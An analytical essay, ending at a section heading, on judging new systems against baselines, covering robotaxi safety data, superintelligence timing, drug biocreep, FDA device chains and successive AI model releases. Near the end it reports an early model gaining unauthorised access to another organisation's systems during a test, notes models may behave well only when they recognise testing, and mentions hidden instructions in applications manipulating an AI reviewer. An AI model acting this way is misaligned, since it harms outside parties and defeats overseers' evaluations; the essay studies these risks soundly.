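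Judging crash descriptions by hand has a different weakness, because the companies write them. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Human readers may be less easily swayed, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of text.

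### Which roads

In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 2.42 in Los Angeles and 2.03 in Phoenix. A robotaxi company with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would have 66 per cent fewer than human drivers in San Francisco, 3 per cent more in Los Angeles and 23 per cent more in Phoenix. A comparison with the national average could therefore make the same cars look safe or dangerous depending on where the company operates.

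Estimates of the human crash rate can differ widely even for one city. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. They included the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries raises its estimate by a factor of about 1.5, so the choice of area probably explains much of the remaining gap.

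Waymo's rate of 0.70 in San Francisco is 90 per cent below its benchmark but 45 per cent below Teoh and colleagues' human rate. The 45 per cent figure understates the difference, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues left out. But a company that was only slightly safer than human drivers could pass or fail depending on which area researchers chose for the comparison.

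Comparisons with human drivers can be unstable before the cars have driven far. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate 3 per cent higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. After 15.8 million miles in the city, Waymo reported 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

The benchmarks don't account for some differences in driving conditions, including time of day, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results therefore can't show how the cars would perform on other roads.

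### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Jang measured how much empty cars affect the injury rate in the more serious crashes of all companies' driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes, 28 per cent of driverless cars' crashes and 44 per cent of driverless cars' crashes with people in the car. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the difference between the human and driverless injury rates. The adjustment isn't exact, because occupied cars may take different routes at different times from empty ones.

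Whether to adjust for empty miles depends on the question being asked. Teoh and colleagues consider it a real benefit if fewer people are exposed to injury, but add that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse that benefit. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.56 per million miles with a passenger, which is 37 per cent below the human rate instead of 68 per cent. For someone deciding whether to replace a trip in their own car with a robotaxi ride, the 37 per cent figure is closer to the effect on the number of crashes, because the robotaxi must also drive to the pick-up point.

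### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Wagner warn that comparing totals can hide an increase in risk for pedestrians and other vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. If driverless cars instead killed 40 occupants and 35 pedestrians, total deaths would fall by a quarter, but pedestrian deaths would rise by three quarters, and the people facing that added risk may never ride in the cars.

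A regulator could prevent this by requiring the machine to match human drivers separately for each group. French tramway rules similarly stop builders from offsetting collective accidents with individual ones. But each group has fewer crashes than the total, so each separate test needs more driving. Teoh and colleagues' confidence intervals for pedestrians and cyclists were too wide to exclude an increase for either. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had a larger dataset and reported 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists. These figures cover injuries, so they don't show whether fewer pedestrians die.

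### Approval before the evidence

Koopman and Wagner also object that a company must decide to deploy a car before it has strong evidence that the car is safer than human drivers, because only large-scale driving can provide that evidence. Repeating hundreds of millions of test miles before each software update would cost too much. If the developer changes the software during a test, the early miles may provide little evidence about the latest version.

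Simulation doesn't remove the problem, because developers build simulations from situations they already know about. Suppose there are 1,000 rare hazards and a car meets each one, on average, once in 10 billion miles. A developer that records 100 million miles of driving will see about 10 of them. The car will still meet one of the other 990 about every 10 million miles. If one in five of these encounters kills someone, the car causes a death every 50 million miles, compared with the US average of one every 92 million.

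Koopman and Wagner propose an approach called positive trust balance. Before deploying a self-driving car, the developer must reasonably expect it to be safe enough, based on as much testing as is practicable. The developer must also follow established engineering standards, use data from operation to find and fix problems, and have a strong safety culture. The developer can deploy with less certainty in return for stricter monitoring afterwards, which includes tracking near misses so that problems can be found without waiting for deaths.

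Suppose the developers think there is an 80 per cent chance that their car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and a 20 per cent chance that it causes 3. The expected rate is 1 death per 100 million miles, slightly better than the human rate of 1.09, but at the higher rate the car would be nearly three times as dangerous as human drivers. If there are 100 near misses for every death, the car will have about 2.5 near misses in its first 5 million miles at the lower rate and about 15 at the higher one. The developers can therefore probably tell which rate is correct while the expected number of deaths is still at most 0.15.

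This approach works only if near misses predict deaths. A car with few near misses could still cause many deaths if it occasionally fails to see a person at all. It also exposes the public to a car that may be worse than the drivers it replaces, and relies on the developer to withdraw the car if the data show poor safety. Koopman and Wagner reject promises of later updates as an excuse for low initial standards. But if a company has a weak safety culture, the public may learn this only after its cars are on the road. The main argument for accepting these risks is that delay can also lead to deaths, which RAND researchers have tried to estimate.

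### What the public asks for

Even strong evidence that a machine is as safe as a human may not satisfy people. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews earlier research on this. Nees (2019) found that most people rate themselves as better than average drivers, so a machine that drives better than average doesn't impress them. In experiments by Liu and colleagues (2020), people found automated cars acceptable only if they were substantially safer than human drivers. Shariff and colleagues (2021) attributed such demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and to greater outrage when a machine causes the harm.

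Most drivers could be right that they are safer than average. In the earlier example, attentive drivers covered 90 per cent of the miles and crashed half as often as the average, because a minority of dangerous drivers raised the average. A machine would have to be twice as safe as the average to match the attentive drivers. If they demanded such a machine, they would in effect be asking for one as safe as the careful and competent driver of the UK Act.

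But this can't justify every demand for extra safety, because some people overestimate their own driving, and moral outrage at machines doesn't depend on how well anyone drives. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

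Using a US survey by the Pew Research Center, Rafe and Das found that people who were more concerned about dangerous driving in their community rated AI's driving ability slightly higher. But these people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their ratings, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### When nobody knows the human error rate

Most organisations know less about their employees' mistakes than police forces and insurers know about crashes. For example, a government department that wants an AI system to help assess grant applications doesn't know how often its human assessors reject applications that deserved money, partly because nobody sees what the rejected applicants would have done with it.

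Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a method for such cases. MARIA stands for "marginal risk assessment without ground truth", where ground truth means a record of the correct answers. It measures only the difference between the new system and the old:

ΔR = R(new) − R(baseline)

Here R is a list of risks, including safety, fairness and privacy, and the assessor estimates the differences from three kinds of evidence:

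- Predictability: whether a system gives the same answer when it repeats a task or when someone rewords the input.
- Capability: how well and how quickly it does the work, including how often it agrees with human reviewers.
- Interaction dominance: how the systems perform against each other in games with simple scoring, such as trying to change each other's beliefs.

One system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the assessor must call the systems incomparable and say what further tests could show which is better.

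Chen and colleagues tried the first two kinds of evidence on a process in which two reviewers score each application from 1 to 5 and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. An AI system would replace one of the first two reviewers. The AI's scores were stable when it repeated the task, though slightly more sensitive to wording than the human scores. It generally agreed with a human reviewer less often than two human reviewers agreed with each other. It saved time, but it may have favoured large suppliers, and applicants could try to manipulate it with instructions hidden in their documents.

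Lee and colleagues applied the same approach to 200 synthetic tender evaluations. They found that decisions were 0.2 percentage points less inconsistent with one AI and one human reviewer than with two human reviewers, and concluded that the new process was no worse and slightly better. But 0.2 per cent of 200 cases is less than one case, which is too little to show an improvement.

These measures also do not measure risk itself. A reviewer who gives every application a 3 is perfectly consistent, but the scores are useless because they don't distinguish one application from another. Agreement with human reviewers does not prove quality either, because an AI system could copy their mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the AI has not learned from the organisation's past decisions in a way that reproduces existing risks.

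For yes-or-no decisions, an organisation can measure the difference in errors directly with a small number of expert checks. Suppose a human and an AI each judge the same 1,000 applications and disagree on 50. In each of those 50 cases, one of them is right. If experts find that the AI was right in 30 and the human in 20, the AI made 10 fewer mistakes overall. The experts don't need to check the other 950 applications, because the human and the AI made the same decisions on them. Chen and colleagues similarly advise saving scarce expert checks for critical cases where the human and the AI disagree.

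This gives the exact difference in the number of mistakes but not the total. The human and the AI might both be wrong in none of the 950 cases where they agree, or in 300 of them. MARIA assumes that the existing process has a tolerable level of risk, because people have used it for years without a major failure or because nothing better exists. If human assessors wrongly reject a third of the good applications, an AI that always agrees with them rejects the same third and has a ΔR of zero for this error.

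## When the status quo is itself dangerous

An AI system that copied human assessors' mistakes could pass a comparison with them because the baseline is poor. Some researchers go further and argue that a poor baseline is itself a reason to accept a risky new system. Their argument has four premises:

1. The present arrangement causes a harm, H.
2. The new system would cause less harm in expectation.
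3. Refusing the new system leaves H in place.
4. The better choice is the one with less expected harm.

When the existing system is more dangerous than the new one, refusing the new one is the worse choice. Suppose a hospital's old infusion pumps kill ten patients a year and new ones would kill five. If a safety officer rejects the new pumps because five deaths are too many, the old pumps stay in use and five more patients die each year than would have died with the new ones.

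### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND quantified this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a rule that lets consumers use automated cars once the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with rules that require them to be 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios for the United States.

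| | Sell cars when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the long run, waiting didn't reduce deaths under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored. At best the totals were comparable, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

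Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars being slightly safer. Human drivers were killing about 37,000 Americans a year. If automated cars drove 5 per cent of all miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. Once they drove 80 per cent of miles and were 90 per cent safer, they would save about 27,000. The result depends on how fast the cars improve and how fast people adopt them. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the user enters both as assumptions, along with the growth in traffic and the future safety of ordinary cars.

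Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn mainly by driving, so keeping them off the roads also keeps them from improving. They found that waiting could do about as well as deploying early only if developers could improve safety quickly without widespread deployment, which they considered implausible. Waymo's record makes such improvement look more plausible. Its cars crashed far less often than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in under ten minutes. But Waymo gained much of its experience on public roads, in a few cities and with a fleet it controlled, which is a middle course between selling cars to everyone and keeping them off the roads.

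The same arithmetic could justify cars that are worse than human drivers. If cars 10 per cent more dangerous than people drove 5 per cent of miles for five years, they would cause about 925 extra deaths. Getting automated cars that save 27,000 lives a year even one year sooner would more than make up for those deaths. Kalra and Groves didn't propose this, and even their most permissive rule requires cars to be safer than people from the start. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, so the right requirement probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

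### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on human extinction, applies the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise soon die.

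His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, it kills everyone at once. With x as the probability of catastrophe, launching immediately increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

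This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1400) and k the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile until the risk, P, satisfies

P ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

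The table gives this limit and the best waiting time for three starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

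These limits depend heavily on how much people value distant years. If each year of life counts 3 per cent less than the one before, the 97 per cent limit falls to 44 per cent. Bostrom's later models include this discounting, a better quality of life after success, and the idea that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. With all three, a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year still leads to a launch after 8.4 years, when the risk is about 21 per cent.

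He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore tentatively advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If testing is possible, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

The models count only the length and quality of the lives of people alive today. They leave out future generations and outcomes worse than death, such as permanent enslavement. Bostrom says this isn't his overall moral view and that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular public policy. He adds that a badly run pause could make matters worse, for example by moving development into secret military programmes.

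Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that these disclaimers let Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that policymakers may draw from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Oliver Habryka similarly criticizes it for stating the surgery analogy without qualification, although the analogy depends on ignoring future people.

### Other ways to reduce the harm

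The argument assumes that refusing the new system leaves the harm in place, but there may be other ways to reduce it. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) argues that promoters' talk of lives saved by self-driving cars has largely silenced discussion of alternatives. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) says there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. One is the Safe System approach, which *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) describes as designing the transport system so that drivers' inevitable mistakes don't kill anyone.

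Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, automated cars would reduce this to 90, and safer streets would reduce it to 70. If the city can afford only one, choosing the cars would mean 20 more deaths a year than choosing the streets. If it can do both, and the cars again prevent a tenth of the deaths, the total falls to 63. Safer streets are therefore a reason to reject the cars only if the two compete for money, road space or political attention, and if the city would actually build the streets. If it rejected the cars and then built no safer streets for 20 years, 200 more people would die than if it had adopted the cars.

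For superintelligence, the main alternatives are medical. Several participants in the discussion of Bostrom's paper suggested research on ageing, or cryonics, which preserves people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but replies that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. His paper includes scenarios in which death rates fall before the launch, but doesn't estimate how likely this is.

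In Bostrom's basic timing model, the acceptable risk of catastrophe at launch depends heavily on the ordinary death rate. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, halving the death rate lowers the acceptable risk from 19 to 10 per cent, and doubling the death rate raises it to 32 per cent. A riskier launch is therefore acceptable under the model when the death rate is higher, even if earlier AI systems caused the increase. Bostrom thinks such systems are more likely to raise death rates than lower them, and gives this as a reason to keep pauses short.

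### Who takes the risk and who gains

Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a reduction in total harm is only a starting point for judging whether a system is acceptable. In the hospital example, the patients who face the risk also receive the benefit, but with driverless cars, a pedestrian may face a new risk so that passengers can be safer.

Everyone faces the same catastrophe from superintelligence, but people differ in what they stand to gain from an early launch. Bostrom acknowledges that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier date. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the basic timing model implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Any launch date is therefore imposed on people whose interests conflict.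 Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier date, because they have less to lose and often have fewer years left.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred did, and the rest lived as long as before, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years instead of 1,400. The highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to about 25 per cent, and 99 per cent of people would face that risk of death with nothing to gain.

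In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others. Other considerations can override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Ordinary traffic can meet this condition, because most people who face its dangers also benefit from roads. A robotaxi service that reduced total deaths by putting pedestrians in more danger would not meet it unless the pedestrians gained enough in some other way. A superintelligence that benefited only one person in a hundred would not meet it either.

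Haggstrom mainly objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon operates only if the patient agrees, but a superintelligence project would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had made the related point in the online discussion that people can study the timing of superintelligence separately from who should decide, just as a patient can use an analysis of the risks without giving up the final decision.

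But people don't consent to the status quo either. Nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the risk from human drivers, and a ban on superintelligence could deprive a dying person of a gamble they would choose to take. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether this would be a harm. One called delayed medical progress a forgone benefit. Another replied that if he dies because someone prevented the development of a cure, that person has harmed him. Forcibly stopping others from developing a cure is different from failing to fund one, so supporters of a ban need to justify it to people who would die waiting. A majority vote wouldn't fully answer either side's objections, because healthy people could outvote the dying, and people willing to gamble could outvote those who aren't. Hansson's test is more demanding because it requires a justification to each person at risk.

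### Many deaths and one extinction

A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in 15 months of ordinary mortality. But counting only expected deaths ignores that extinction would also prevent later generations from existing and leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas humanity survives ordinary mortality and can still correct its mistakes.

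One participant in the discussion noted that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as the certainty of killing 97 per cent of people. Most people would find the second choice monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model wasn't meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were equally good. If so, comparing expected deaths isn't enough to decide whether to launch.

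The same participant also calculated what would happen if people gave even a little weight to future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people were willing to give up 10 per cent of that, they could wait 11 years. About a quarter of those alive today would die in the meantime, but the risk of catastrophe would fall from 19 to 6 per cent.

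Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead compares the risk from superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. If humanity cares only about its survival, and h is the yearly rate of catastrophe from other causes, it should wait until

P / (1 − P) = h / k

If h is 0.1 per cent and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the acceptable risk is about 1 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent would take 29 years to fall that far, and about half the people now alive would die in that time. If h is 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk is about 4.5 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to gamble on a risk of a few per cent, and worried that selfish people would accept more. Even when survival is all that counts, a dangerous baseline can justify some risk, though far less than in Bostrom's model.

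### The reversal test

People who reject a risky change may just prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check for this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is the best, since only a few of the possible levels can be.

Their main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence, but *Reversal test*, an entry on the website LessWrong, applies the idea to lifespan. Someone who thinks it would be bad for people to live much longer should say whether shorter lives would be better. If not, they need to explain why the current world average of about 73 years is ideal. This challenge supports Bostrom's premise that deaths from ageing are a serious harm, which some people deny. But it doesn't show how large a risk of extinction anyone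 should accept to prevent those deaths.

The test is also not an argument for faster AI development. People who oppose any change in pace have to explain why the present one is best, but those who want to slow development down pass the test because they aren't defending the present pace.

Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo can be justified. One possible reason is that a change is irreversible. A city can reverse its decision about robotaxis, either by allowing them later or by withdrawing them if they prove dangerous. A decision to postpone superintelligence can usually be reversed too, although people who die in the meantime lose their chance to benefit. A launch that kills everyone can't be reversed, so someone may reasonably wait for better evidence even if they think the present situation is bad.

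## How a moving baseline lets risk accumulate

A baseline can also start safe and become dangerous later. If a regulator compares each new system with the last one approved, and allows each one to be slightly worse, risk can rise a lot without anyone deciding to accept the total increase.

### The arithmetic of small margins

Let R₀ be the risk of the original system and Rₙ the risk of the nth system approved after it. If each system may exceed the previous one's risk by δ, the rule allows

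Rₙ ≤ R₀ + nδ

or, if the margin is a proportion,

Rₙ ≤ kⁿ · R₀

With a fixed baseline, the limit stays at R₀ + δ, or k · R₀, however many systems the regulator approves.

Suppose the original system causes 100 deaths a year and each new system may cause up to 5 per cent more deaths than the last. If every system uses the full margin, the limit doubles after 15 approvals and reaches 322 deaths a year after 24. With a fixed baseline and the same margin, the limit stays at 105.

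These figures are maximums, reached only if every system uses its whole margin. A moving baseline can also become stricter. If engineers have cut deaths from 100 to 60 a year, a new system that causes 90 passes against the original baseline but fails against the latest one, so a fixed baseline would let safety fall back to its original level.

Risk can accumulate even without a margin, because tests make mistakes. Suppose developers submit twenty systems that are each worse than the baseline, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a worse system. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

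1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

With a moving baseline, a system that passes by mistake becomes the standard for the next one, so one mistake can make the next more harmful. A fixed baseline doesn't reduce the chance of passing a system by mistake, but it prevents this effect because the next system still has to match the original.

If the regulator approves every system that nobody has shown to be worse than its predecessor, the chance of approving a worse one can be far higher than 5 per cent. Suppose the old system causes 100 crashes on average during a trial and the new one 110. Chance alone can easily produce a gap that large, so a conventional test would miss the increase about 83 per cent of the time.

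### Biocreep in drug trials

When an effective treatment already exists, doctors often can't ethically give patients a placebo. Researchers instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is no more than a set margin worse than the standard one. If the new treatment passes, it may become the standard in the next trial. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) defines biocreep as the loss of effectiveness that can build up over several such rounds.

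Regulators typically want the non-inferiority margin to preserve at least half of the standard drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. Suppose the first drug saves 80 lives per 1,000 patients compared with a placebo. If each new drug is compared with the one before it, a second could pass by saving 40, a third by saving 20 and a fourth by saving 10.

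*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of stents or valves from different manufacturers often allowed a relative margin above 1.5, so the new device could carry over 50 per cent more risk than the old one. Three successive comparisons at a margin of 1.5, each against the previous device, would allow about 3.4 times the original risk. Many of the trials in the review offered patients no clear benefit in exchange for the added risk.

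Badly run trials make biocreep more likely. If patients in each group switch to the other group's treatment, the groups' results become more alike, which makes an inferior drug more likely to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 per cent of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. Over twenty independent trials of inferior drugs, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one would rise from 40 per cent to between 81 and 88 per cent.

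*Through the looking glass* describes a more general weakness of non-inferiority trials. A trial that can't distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one will probably find no difference between the new drug and the old. This result counts in the new drug's favour in a non-inferiority trial, though it would count against the drug in an ordinary trial, which tries to show that a drug is better than the alternative.

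Even so, biocreep may be uncommon. In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010), Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of non-inferiority trials, varying the quality of the new drugs, the choice of comparator and how the analysis handled uncertainty about the comparator's effect. Biocreep was rare unless the comparator's effect had changed since the trials that first established it.

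One reason is that a non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the new drug. A trial large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of accepting a drug exactly as good as the standard has only a 2.5 per cent chance of accepting one that is worse by the full margin, and a 37 per cent chance of accepting one that is worse by half the margin. Three drugs in a row, each worse than the last by half the margin, would all pass only about 5 per cent of the time.

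This protection fails if the old drug has become less effective. Suppose an antibiotic once cured 80 patients in 100, while 40 recovered without treatment, so researchers set a margin of 20. Bacteria then become resistant, and the antibiotic now cures only 50. A new drug that cures 35 is within the margin, although more patients would recover without treatment.

### Chains of approved devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices by comparing them with earlier devices. Under its 510(k) process, a manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device sold before 1976 or legally marketed since. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses "predicate creep" for the gradual change when each device differs slightly from its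 predicate, for example in its materials, its power source or the part of the body it treats.

The best-known case is the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced it back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant without a clinical trial. The manufacturer recalled it in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed a replacement within five years.

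Surgical meshes have similarly long ancestries. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These are undercounts, because in 128 cases the records didn't identify a device's predicates. Pai (2021) notes in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that such chains make it hard to work out why the FDA originally considered a device equivalent.

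A device descended from a long line of earlier ones isn't necessarily more dangerous than they were, since each could have improved on the last. But if nobody measures the risk at each step, nobody can tell whether the devices are getting safer or more dangerous.

AI devices now rely on the same process. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026) reports that 97.1 per cent of 1,016 authorised AI devices went through 510(k), and that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2 per cent. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues examined devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chains of predicates, especially in radiology.

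More recent figures are similar. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024 had 141 different primary predicates, and 50 of these, or 35 per cent, didn't use AI. Equivalence to a device without AI is weak evidence about errors specific to AI, such as poor results on scans from a hospital whose equipment was missing from the training data.

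There is little sign so far that this has caused serious harm. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved a device's AI. But a recall happens only after somebody notices a problem, and a missed tumour may look like an ordinary diagnostic error.

### AI models compared with their predecessors

Developers of frontier models usually publish a system card with each release, which describes how they tested the model. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that these models responded about as well as its previous ones to prompts on user wellbeing, bias and prohibited uses, but were worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm.

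Reporting such regressions is useful, but a finding that a model does "about as well as the previous model" can hide a trend. If harmful answers became 10 per cent more common with each release, testers might see no clear difference between successive models, but the rate would nearly double after seven releases. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic followed Opus 4.6 with at least three models, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. At that pace, seven releases would take less than two years.

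Tests of AI models can also fail in the same way as a trial that can't tell a good drug from a bad one. If two models both behave well because they recognise that they are being tested, the results will show no difference between them, even if they behave very differently in ordinary use.

For dangerous abilities, evaluators sometimes compare a model with a trend as well as with its predecessor. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It found that Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview, and judged the advance to be roughly on trend. But a trend already includes growth, so if an ability doubles with every release, five successive models can all be on trend while the ability grows 32-fold.

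The growth is clearer when evaluators ask the same question about successive models. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In a summary in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called that model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but said it was unsure.

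### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic also uses its experience with earlier models as evidence about dangers that tests might miss. The main concern is misalignment, which here means acting on aims that a model's developer or a reasonable person would object to. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argues that this experience makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in its newest models. Pervasive misalignment would appear in a wide range of situations, so people should have a good chance of noticing it in training or testing.

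Anthropic had used similar evidence before. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 has a section on experience with prior models and an appendix on Opus 4.6's continuity with them. The appendix uses this continuity as evidence that deception hasn't undermined the evaluations, and as a reason to trust the automated tools that evaluate and monitor the model. Two months later, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview again cited experience with prior models as evidence.

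The argument is reasonable when a company trains successive models in similar ways. If twenty models have turned out not to be severely misaligned, the twenty-first probably isn't either. But twenty is a small sample. If each model had an independent 14 per cent chance of being severely misaligned, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none of the twenty was. If testers would notice only half of all cases, a rate of 28 per cent would give the same chance of a clean record.

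A company therefore needs other evidence to conclude that hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also relies on experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of how it trained the new models, and direct tests of their behaviour. This evidence makes its argument stronger than a 510(k) comparison, which can rest on equivalence to a single predicate device.

The record of earlier models may also be incomplete, and it can look clean partly because nobody has looked for problems. In January 2026, for example, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic didn't discover this until August, six months after it had rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model had been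 told it was in a simulation without internet access, so the incident isn't proof of a hidden aim. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

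In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no independent access to the record of earlier models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

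In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably know by now if misalignment were pervasive. His agreement assumes that Model 2, Anthropic's most capable internal model, resembles other Claude models in this respect. He also thinks Anthropic may put too much weight on one of its points about earlier models.

### When a jump in ability breaks the argument

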